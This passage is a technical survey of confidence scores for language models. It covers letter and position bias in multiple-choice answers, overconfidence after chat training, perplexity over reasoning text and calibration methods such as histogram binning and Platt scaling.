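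### Preference for a letter or a position

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 30B on 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly over the four letters. It chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. On MMLU, its accuracy was 53% with the options in their original order, 68% when the right answer was always A and 41% when it was always D.

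Zheng and colleagues tested whether bias came from the options' letters or their positions. They first shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and then removed them entirely. To measure bias, they grouped questions by correct letter and took the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 percentage points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, although some of their 20 models also had a clear position bias. The comparison is imperfect because removing the letters also changes how the model has to answer. Removing them usually lowers accuracy too, so it is a poor remedy.

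Models also differ in which options they favour. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of this bias as well established but its direction as disputed, with some researchers finding a preference for A and others for later options.

A model's bias towards an option letter can change both its answer and its confidence score. Suppose a model would give Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 based on the content alone, but its letter bias weights A over B by 0.7 to 0.3. If the two influences multiply, as Zheng and colleagues assume, the option probabilities are as follows.

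| Order | Canberra | Sydney | Answer and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canberra, B Sydney | 0.78 | 0.22 | Canberra, 0.78 |
| A Sydney, B Canberra | 0.39 | 0.61 | Sydney, 0.61 |
| Mean of the two orders | 0.58 | 0.42 | Canberra, 0.58 |

The last row shows the standard remedy, which is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability:

$$\tilde{P}(o) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} P(\text{letter of } o \text{ in order } I \mid x, I)$$

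Here *o* is an option and *I* ranges over the set of orders. Using every order takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Moving each option one place along at a time, so that every option has each letter once, takes only four runs for four options.

Zheng and colleagues reduce the computation further with PriDe, a method that estimates the letter preference separately. For each letter, it takes the geometric mean of the letter's probability over the different option orders, then rescales the results to sum to one. Each option appears once under each letter, so the content affects all letters equally and its influence cancels. In the example, the geometric means are 0.69 for A and 0.29 for B, which rescale to the true preference of 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the first row's probabilities by these values and rescaling gives Canberra 0.60, which equals the belief based on content.

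PriDe can estimate the model's preference for certain option letters on a few questions and apply that estimate to the rest. If it tries four option orders for 5% of the questions and one for the others, it averages 1.15 runs per question. This assumes the preference is similar across questions, so Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating it again when the subject changes. PriDe also cannot correct a mismatch between the first-token choice and the written answer. In *Look at the Text*, when more than half the first-token choices differed from the written answers, the written answers had less letter bias than the first-token choices did after PriDe's correction.

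Khan and colleagues tested what averaging does to confidence scores, using 1,200 questions per model from four benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-0.6B, one order | Qwen3-0.6B, four orders | Qwen3-1.7B, one order | Qwen3-1.7B, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.494 | 0.547 | 0.674 | 0.713 |
| Mean confidence | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.914 | 0.797 |
| ECE | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| AUROC | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.796 |

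Calibration improved much more than discrimination, partly because averaging tends to lower the scores. When different orders favour different options, no option keeps a high average. This helps an overconfident model but can also make a model underconfident. Khan and colleagues also tested a compressed version of the smaller model, which chose the first option 78% of the time regardless of its content. Averaging over four orders made it underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.39 and an accuracy of 0.48. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, a larger gain than for either uncompressed model, because its single-order scores had depended so heavily on position.

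For these models, a calibration set could probably correct much of the overconfidence with a single run per question, but it could not improve accuracy as averaging over option orders did. Averaging did not remove all the effects of order, though. When Khan and colleagues reversed the options and averaged over another four orders, the answer still changed on 19% of questions for the smaller uncompressed model and 15% for the larger.

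Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, also ran this kind of test on larger recent models, placing the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then B, C and D. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for models without a built-in reasoning mode or with it switched off.

| Model | Direct answer | With "Let's think step by step" |
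|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The direct answers support this only loosely, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had nearly twice the gap of the 8-billion one. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for six of the eight models, but it had done little for GPT-3.5 in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Bias remained larger in some other languages, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 21 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no position bias in its reasoning mode.

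Scores can be biased even when the gap in accuracy is small. If a letter preference lowers an option's probability from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, so the accuracy test cannot detect the change. Reasoning benefits the final answer but does not correct probabilities read before the reasoning starts.

Training is another way to avoid the extra computation of repeated runs. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) groups several orderings of each question's options and trains the model to choose the same option in all of them.

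### Probability in the right place but wrongly divided

A model can put nearly all its probability on valid options and still divide it incorrectly among them. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, using prompts where simple arithmetic gives the correct probabilities. In one, a person reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability of red is 99/197, or about 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

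One study tested 12 models on marble colours, on word problems such as which species of tree was struck by lightning, and on drawing a whole number uniformly at random from a range. On the marble questions, GPT-4o's option mass (the total probability it gave to the listed options) was close to 1, so checking it would not have revealed a problem.

The researchers measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is perfect. On the marble questions, a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour had a distance of 0.15, compared with 0.30 for GPT-3.5, the best chat model, and 0.40 for GPT-4o. On the word problems, every chat model did worse than a rule that gives 100% to the more numerous option.

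Irrelevant details also affected how the models divided probability between the colours. GPT-4o mini often favoured the first colour in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the second. GPT-4o mini was also affected by which colours were used, tending to pick the more numerous colour when white came first but the first colour when white came second. Reordering the options would therefore expose part of the problem, but averaging over orders could not fix a model that puts almost all its probability on red because there is one extra red marble.

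Even if "red" is the best single guess, the chat models made a mistake by always writing it, because Lovering and colleagues had instructed them to match their probabilities to the numbers. Anyone who read the 99.7% as confidence would expect red almost every time, but it would come up only about half the time.

The result applies to exam questions only by analogy. The marble prompts test whether a model reproduces chances it can work out from the text, whereas a confidence score on an exam question should reflect the model's own uncertainty about a fact. A model could reproduce such chances badly and still represent its own uncertainty reasonably well. Still, the marble results show that neither a high option mass nor a sensible choice guarantees a sensible score.

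*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* covers a similar case, in which a model picks a number freely from a range. It finds that instruction training makes models favour particular numbers more strongly. This unevenness comes from the model's own probabilities, and the usual discarding of improbable tokens before sampling adds little to it. A free choice has no correct probabilities to compare with, so the study does not repeat the marble test on newer models.

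## How well do the raw scores track correctness in pretrained, chat and reasoning models?

In large pretrained models, the probability of the chosen option can be close to the chance that it is correct. Chat training usually makes these probabilities too high, although in the more accurate chat models, right answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Long reasoning makes both scores harder to interpret, because the probability of the final answer then depends on everything the model has written before it.

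### Pretrained models

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested four pretrained models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and four other sets including MMLU. Each prompt labelled the options with letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

Bigger models were better calibrated in almost every case, and adding solved examples to the prompt also helped. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's own format, which doesn't label the options with letters and requires the model to write out the text of its choice. The BIG Bench tasks with the highest accuracy were not noticeably the best calibrated.

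Large models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Familiar falsehoods may therefore harm calibration less when the model can compare them with the true answer in a list of options.

The calibration curves in this work make the models look a little better calibrated than they are, because they pool the probabilities of all the options. On a four-option question, three of the four probabilities belong to wrong options, and many of those are presumably close to zero and easy to get right. The ECE figures use only the top option, as the maximum normalised softmax does. Kadavath and colleagues note that this makes the error larger, but the error still fell as the models grew.

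The same models did badly when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. The researchers point out that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the options, whereas choosing "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each option is correct on its own. Good calibration on ordinary questions is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems.

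In an appendix, the researchers tested the average loss per token of the greedy answer to open questions. This loss is the negative logarithm of inverse perplexity, so a lower loss always means a higher inverse perplexity. Right answers to TriviaQA questions tended to have a lower loss than wrong ones, and the loss also somewhat predicted success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They averaged the loss because harder programming problems need longer answers, so a sum would have mixed the effect of length with that of the probabilities.

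They also sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated their entropy. They expected a model that could answer correctly to keep giving the same answer. On programming problems, this measure got worse at predicting success as the models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs. A score based on how concentrated the probability is can therefore become less useful as a model improves, at least on tasks with many right answers.

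### Why chat training sharpens the probabilities

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example replies. Preference training then raises the probability of replies that people prefer, which can reward exaggeration.

Suppose the evidence in a question makes option A right 70% of the time and option B right 30% of the time. In pretraining, the model gets the best average log-probability by giving A exactly 0.7. Now suppose preference training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks A with probability *p*, its expected reward is

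$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

Expected reward is highest at *p* = 1, so the best policy always picks A. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Under the standard penalty with strength β, each option's best new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power of its expected reward divided by β. If β is 0.2, the odds of A over B rise from 2.3 to about 17, and the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.95. The model still gives the right option the higher probability, but that probability is now far too high.

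In a quick test, Kadavath and colleagues found that chat versions of their models looked very miscalibrated until the logits were divided by a temperature of 2.5. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separated doubt about the answer from doubt about the format of the reply. Let *F* be the event that the reply starts directly with an option letter. Then

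$$P(A_k \mid x) = P(A_k \mid x, F)\; P(F \mid x)$$

For single-letter options, the second factor is the option mass and the first is the option's normalised probability.

He et al. compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their chat versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, on seven tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the pretrained models' raw label probabilities were too low, because these models seldom began a reply with an option letter. Five examples raised the total probability on the option letters, and the label probabilities were then well calibrated. The chat models usually began with a letter but were overconfident with or without examples. Rescaling the probabilities over the options can correct for a low total, but not for a chat model that puts too much of its probability on one option.

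The researchers also followed two 7-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Mistral, through chat training and measured their confidence on MMLU. During supervised fine-tuning, confidence rose in the Llama model but stayed the same in the Mistral model. During preference training, it rose in both, and sharply in the Mistral model. Two models are too few to tell how much each stage usually contributes.

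A more controlled experiment used a very simple task, in which Llama 7B had to pick the option that contained a given English word. The researchers trained some copies only on the format of the reply, some only on the choice of option, and some on both, then tested them all on MMLU. Training on the format alone left the model about as well calibrated as the pretrained model with five examples. Training on the choice made it overconfident, and it was most overconfident when the preferred and rejected replies differed only in the option chosen.

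Training the model to pick out a word made it more confident in its answers about law and chemistry, even though the training taught it nothing about either subject. This is good evidence that chat training can raise confidence in general, not only on the tasks it covers. It comes from one small model, though, and He and colleagues call their format-only training a proof of concept because ordinary conversations don't separate format from content so neatly.

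### Ranking and calibration in chat models

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice question sets, using two prompt phrasings, and collected about 600,000 responses. They used the raw label probability as the score, without rescaling it over the options. This should make little difference for models that answer in the requested format.

Most of the models were clearly overconfident. How well the score ranked their answers varied a great deal, as this selection shows.

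| Chat model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC. Its correlation with calibration error was only −0.21 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.47). Plaut and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they will get better at ranking their answers but not at calibration, as long as developers keep training chat models in the same way.

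The first half of this conclusion has more support than the second. With only 14 models, the measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration error might still fall quite strongly with accuracy. Accuracy also doesn't fully predict AUROC. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR were almost equally accurate, but SOLAR's AUROC was 0.16 lower. Model size predicted AUROC less well than accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.58 among the 12 models of known size.

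More accurate models tend to have higher AUROCs, but this pattern holds less consistently across question sets. Averaged over models, TruthfulQA had the lowest accuracy (46%) but an AUROC of 0.67, close to the figure for MMLU. WinoGrande, which asks whom or what an ambiguous word refers to, had an accuracy of 59% and an AUROC of only 0.58. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences explain its low AUROC, though GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.78 on this dataset.

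Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability lowered AUROC for 10 of the 12 models whose logits were available, so the softmax does not seem to lose much information that is useful for ranking multiple-choice answers.

Results for newer models are similar. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning. The score was a softmax over the option letters, with a temperature fitted on separate questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 across a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA (a set of factual questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Confidence that the models stated in words had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68.

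These AUROCs are no higher than those of the better models from 2024, but the questions were hard (accuracy was between 29% and 65%), so the result does not show that progress in ranking has stopped.

Kumaran also later asked each model to either stand by its answer or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted correctness, while the option probabilities predicted both about equally well. The part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could not account for predicted correctness no better than chance. These results favour using the option probabilities rather than stated confidence for models that answer without reasoning.

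For free-text answers too, good ranking and good calibration don't always go together. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested a score that combines the token probabilities of short free-text answers from 11 models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its average ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC was 0.68. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the ECE was much worse, at 0.39, but the AUROC was better, at 0.84. Someone who checked the score's calibration on SciQ and then read it as the probability of a correct answer on PopQA would be badly misled.

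### Abstaining with an overconfident score

An overconfident score can still be useful for deciding when a model should decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a calibrated score, the threshold would therefore be one half for *c* = 1 and two thirds for *c* = 2, but two thirds is too low if the score is overconfident.

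Plaut and colleagues instead chose the threshold that earned the most points on 20 labelled questions. This worked almost as well as using half of all the questions, but using 10 gave much worse results. With *c* = 2, abstaining improved the score of every model. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 60.0 to 65.2 points per 100 questions and Llama 3 70B from 35.2 to 46.5.

Without abstention, GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR scored nearly the same, at 1.7 and 1.5 points. With abstention, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27.0 and SOLAR only 9.4, because SOLAR's probabilities separated its wrong answers from its right ones less well.

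Falcon 7B's score rose from −112.9 to −2.7, still below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question, so the gains for weak models are less impressive than they look. For *c* = 1, accurate models gained little or nothing, because nearly every time they declined, they gave up a point they would have earned by answering.

### The probability of an answer after reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and it has often stated its conclusion by the time it writes the final letter. This makes the letter easy to predict, so its probability mostly measures how likely the model is to copy that conclusion.

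Suppose a model reasons its way to C in 60% of attempts at a question and to B in the other 40%. At the end of each attempt, it gives the letter it has argued for a probability of 0.99. Every single reply then has a score of 0.99, whichever letter it contains. The probability that the model answers C is an average over all the reasoning *r* that it might have written:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(C \mid x, r)$$

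In this example, the average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The score from one reply does not reflect this disagreement, so estimating the average requires sampling the reasoning several times.

A model that has checked its solution properly should assign its final answer a probability near 1. But a mistake in the reasoning, like 7 × 8 = 54 in the earlier example, can also lead to a probability near 1.

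*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, when a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the question, from confidence afterwards, when it can use the reasoning to estimate whether its particular answer is right. In the example, if C is correct, the right confidence before reasoning would be 0.60. After reasoning, a perfect score would be 1 for attempts that reached C and 0 for those that reached B.

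Kumaran's results suggest that option probabilities become much less useful as confidence scores after a model reasons. The probabilities were available for seven combinations of model and question set, four with a preview of Gemini Flash 3 and three with Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the option probabilities in four of the seven, whereas the option probabilities usually had the higher AUROC in models that answered directly. In the median combination, correctness explained less than 1% of the variation in the option probabilities.

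Kumaran attributes this to uncertainty being spread over the reasoning instead of concentrated in the answer token. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because the probabilities were taken at a checkpoint within or after the reasoning and were not always those of the final written letter. The option probabilities were also competitive in three of the seven comparisons, so they still have some value after reasoning.

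*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found a similar narrowing in token probabilities during step-by-step solutions. Four scores based on token log-probabilities were mostly above 0.8 whether or not the final answer was right, and their rank correlation with correctness at the first step was only 0.17. Calibration got worse as the reasoning went on. The comparison for early steps is not quite fair, because the study judged them only by whether the final answer was correct.

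### Perplexity over the reasoning

Computing inverse perplexity over the whole reply avoids relying on one nearly certain token, but easy tokens can then dilute a doubtful one, far more in a long reasoning text than in a short answer. If 1,999 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and a mistaken one has 0.1, the score is 0.899, compared with 0.900 if all 2,000 had a probability of 0.9.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, tested perplexity on complete worked solutions. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model prompted to work step by step, on fairly hard problems from the MATH set. Perplexity did not clearly separate right solutions from wrong ones, and outputs that contained no answer received a disproportionate share of the best scores.

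Repetition explains part of this. Once a model has written the same sentence several times, the next copy is very easy to predict, so a model stuck in a loop can have very low perplexity. Kang and colleagues also found that longer solutions tended to have lower perplexity, which fits the general bias of averaging towards long answers.

Self-certainty, which measures how unevenly the model spreads its probability at each token, did better. In one example, a solution began with a wrong factorisation but did the remaining steps correctly. Perplexity gave those later steps about the same confidence as the steps of a correct solution, while self-certainty gave them less.

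The researchers then used each score to choose one solution from a set of samples on newer mathematics problems. Perplexity helped when the set was small but fell behind scores based on the full distribution once there were 16 or more samples. This is probably because a larger set contains more solutions that are wrong but very predictable, and choosing by perplexity favours them. Outputs with no answer cannot explain the result, because the researchers had already removed them.

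Even self-certainty selected correct answers less often than majority voting. With 32 samples, choosing the solution with the highest self-certainty gave 22.0% accuracy, taking the most common answer gave 26.3%, and using the first answer gave 17.7%. Self-certainty also improved on the first answer in a small test with a reasoning model, but Kang and colleagues did not report perplexity for that model.

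A more recent test is less favourable to scores over reasoning text in general. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score at each position is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely tokens. It is high when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities. DeepConf, a widely used method, averages these values over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the score for the whole solution.

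Mallappa compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not inflate the results. The last column shows the results after removing the part of the score that can be predicted from length.

| Problems | AUROC of the confidence score | AUROC of length alone (shorter is better) | AUROC of the score with length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.585 | 0.715 | 0.486 |
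| GSM8K | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With the effect of length removed, the score predicted correctness no better than guessing. Length was clearly informative even among solutions to the same problem, where the difficulty is fixed.

Taking the lowest window average makes the score depend on length, because a longer solution has more windows and so more chances of a low one. Mallappa tested this on long MATH500 solutions and found that the score was 0.74 lower when computed on the first 6,144 tokens than on the first 2,048. With the tokens of the same solutions shuffled, the drop was only 0.15, which suggests that slow drifts in confidence cause most of it. Averaging over the whole solution avoids this problem, but that average also predicted correctness no better than chance after controlling for length.

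Confidence also dropped sharply when the model wrote words like "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens, in right and wrong solutions alike. These words often mark the point where a model goes back to check its work. A score that averages over the reasoning, as perplexity can, will penalise a solution for such checks even when they catch a mistake. Wrong solutions did contain slightly more of these words, so the penalty is partly justified.

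These results come from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare. The score also differs from inverse perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Repeating the test with perplexity and a larger model would be worthwhile before concluding that only length matters.

### Perplexity before the reasoning

Perplexity may be more useful for deciding whether a model needs to reason at all. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025), models first answered without reasoning. The system kept that answer if its perplexity was low enough. Otherwise, the model answered again with reasoning. The first answer is short, so its perplexity isn't subject to the problems of long reasoning text.

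The researchers tested three models on seven sets of questions. They chose the threshold using 10% of the questions, aiming to lose no more than one percentage point of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, always direct | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, perplexity threshold | Questions sent to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 100% |
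| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 100% |

Perplexity was clearly informative for GPT-OSS-20B. Using it to choose which 70.6% of the questions to reason on gave an accuracy of 78.9%, compared with an expected 72.3% or so for a random choice. Skipping reasoning on the other 29.4% saved only 66 of the 483 tokens that reasoning adds per question, probably because the skipped questions were easy and needed little reasoning.

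For both Qwen3 models, no threshold reduced reasoning without losing too much accuracy. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's perplexity scores fell in a narrow range, so a threshold could not separate the answers that needed reasoning from those that didn't. Asking Qwen3-32B whether its direct answer was true worked better, cutting reasoning to 74% of questions with a one-point loss of accuracy. The same method saved almost no reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B, so the best score has to be found separately for each model.

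A perfect rule for deciding when to reason would have GPT-OSS-20B reason on only 46% of questions and reach 85.0% accuracy. This is more accurate than reasoning on every question because reasoning sometimes turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one.

A related approach monitors the model during its reasoning and stops it when it seems sure. *Think Just Enough* (2025) does this using entropy instead of perplexity, and reports using 25% to 50% less computation with no loss of accuracy. The method works only for models whose entropy separates right from wrong answers, and the study attributes this separation to advanced post-training. Chat training, by contrast, damages calibration, though a stopping rule needs only good discrimination.

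### Rewording the prompt or the answer

For multiple-choice questions, Plaut and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between their two phrasings of the prompt. This is reassuring, since scores whose overall ranking of answers depended on the prompt's wording would be hard to trust, but confidence on individual questions could still have risen or fallen.

Xia and colleagues looked at individual questions, using short free-text answers. They measured three things:

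- **Robustness.** The researchers kept the question fixed and used ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the score over answers with the same meaning.
- **Stability.** They sampled ten answers to a single prompt and computed the same quantity over the largest group of answers with the same meaning.
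- **Sensitivity.** This is how much larger the difference in score is between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

The table gives averages over the models, first for SciQ and then for PopQA. Platt scaling calibrates the raw score by fitting a scale and a shift to it.

| Score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
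| The same after Platt scaling | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the answer | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |

A robustness of 0.95 means that rewording the instructions typically moved the score by about 0.05. That is small enough for most purposes but could matter for an answer close to a threshold. Xia and colleagues are more worried about sensitivity, which was low for every method. A score that barely changes when the answer changes does little to help choose between answers. Raw token probabilities were among the more sensitive methods, while stated confidence was much less sensitive.

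Robustness, stability and sensitivity depend heavily on how spread out the scores are. Platt scaling squeezed the scores closer together, which raised robustness and stability and cut sensitivity to about a quarter or less, but left the AUROC unchanged. A score can also be sensitive without tracking correctness. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, random scores of 0 or 1 had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as the token probabilities on SciQ, but could be told apart by their stability, which was only 0.72.

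The tests covered only factual questions in English, and every prompt included an instruction to answer without explanation, so the answers were short. Longer answers can be worded in more ways, so their scores would probably be less stable. The tests also left out multiple-choice questions, where reordering the options can change both the answer and its score.

### Access to the probabilities

Both scores require token probabilities, which not every service supplies. In 2024 Plaut and colleagues could get probabilities but not logits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. In 2026 Kumaran computed option probabilities for GPT-4o and the preview of Gemini Flash 3, but described stated confidence as the only measure available for many widely used models, including reasoning and non-reasoning models.

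Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record whatever they need. Mallappa stored the 20 most likely tokens at every position for 22 million tokens of reasoning. Generation took 84 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

If a commercial service returns only a few alternatives for each token, some of the option letters needed for the maximum normalised softmax may be missing. Inverse perplexity is unaffected. After long reasoning, the missing letters hardly change the softmax score. For example, if C has a probability of 0.998 and the least likely returned token has 0.0001, three missing letters can add at most 0.0003 to the options' total probability, so the score is at least 0.9997. But if most answers score this high, their ranking depends on differences in the fourth decimal place, so the missing letters can change the ranking.

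If a service hides a model's reasoning and returns probabilities only for the visible answer, a developer cannot compute perplexity over the reasoning. The developer can still compute the answer's perplexity, but it depends on the hidden reasoning, so a high confidence score may only mean that the answer repeats a conclusion reached there.

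## How do calibration methods turn each score into a probability?

A calibration method uses labelled answers to estimate how often answers with a given raw score are correct, then replaces the score with that frequency. If the model was right on 60% of the calibration-set answers with raw scores near 0.87, a new answer with a raw score of 0.87 gets a probability of about 0.60. Calibration doesn't change the language model or its answers. The methods differ mainly in how they combine evidence from answers with similar scores, since a calibration set rarely has enough answers with exactly the same score.

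### Histogram binning

Histogram binning groups similar scores and measures the accuracy of each group. The version that Detommaso and colleagues use has three steps:

1. Round every raw score to the nearest point on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each grid point, find the fraction of calibration-set answers that are correct.
3. Give that fraction to every new answer whose raw score rounds to the same point.

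If 200 answers in the calibration set have scores that round to 0.9 and 140 of them are right, every new answer whose score rounds to 0.9 is given a probability of 0.70. This replacement removes all the calibration error on the calibration set itself.

For new answers, 0.70 is only an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the bin has 200 answers and 0.10 if it has 20. Narrower bins therefore give noisier scores. Equal-width bins also work poorly for inverse perplexity when nearly all the raw scores lie between 0.9 and 1. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this problem.

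A related method, isotonic regression, sets its bins from the data. It starts with a separate bin for each distinct score and merges neighbouring bins whenever the lower-scoring one has higher accuracy. It continues until accuracy never falls as the score rises.

A calibration map that always gives a higher output for a higher input doesn't change the ranking of questions, so it doesn't change the AUROC either. Histogram binning can change both. It gives all the answers in a bin the same probability, and if the answers near 0.8 are more accurate than those near 0.9, it reverses the order of the two bins. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order.

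### Linear scaling on the log-odds

Linear scaling fits a smooth curve with only two parameters. It first converts the raw score *s* to log-odds, log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which can take any value from minus infinity to infinity. It multiplies the log-odds by a slope *b*, adds an intercept *a*, and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = a + b\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

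For example, a raw score of 0.87 has log-odds of log(0.87 / 0.13) = 1.90. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.6, the calibrated log-odds are 0.5 × 1.90 − 0.6 = 0.35, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.35) = 0.59.

| Raw score | Log-odds | After slope and intercept | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.87 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.70 | 0.85 |
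| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.85 | 0.95 |

A slope below 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a negative intercept lowers them all. A positive slope keeps the ranking the same. Detommaso and colleagues choose the slope and intercept that minimise the squared error on the calibration set. Many others minimise the negative log-probability of the correctness labels instead, which makes the method a logistic regression, usually called Platt scaling.

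Some researchers apply Platt scaling to the raw score without taking log-odds first, which can work badly for inverse perplexity. Lin, Liu and colleagues did this in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), with 14 models that fixed bugs and made other changes to existing code. They compared several scores, including inverse perplexity and the probability of the least likely token. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on bug fixes. A fix counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and 32.8% did.

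| Raw score before Platt scaling | ECE | Brier score | Bins in use, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse perplexity | 0.02 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Least likely token | 0.05 | 0.18 | 8 |

Calibrated inverse perplexity has the lower ECE but is nearly useless. Giving every fix a score of 0.328 would result in a Brier score of 0.22, almost the same as that of the calibrated scores. Across the 14 models, its calibrated scores fell into only one to three bins, compared with five to nine for the least likely token.

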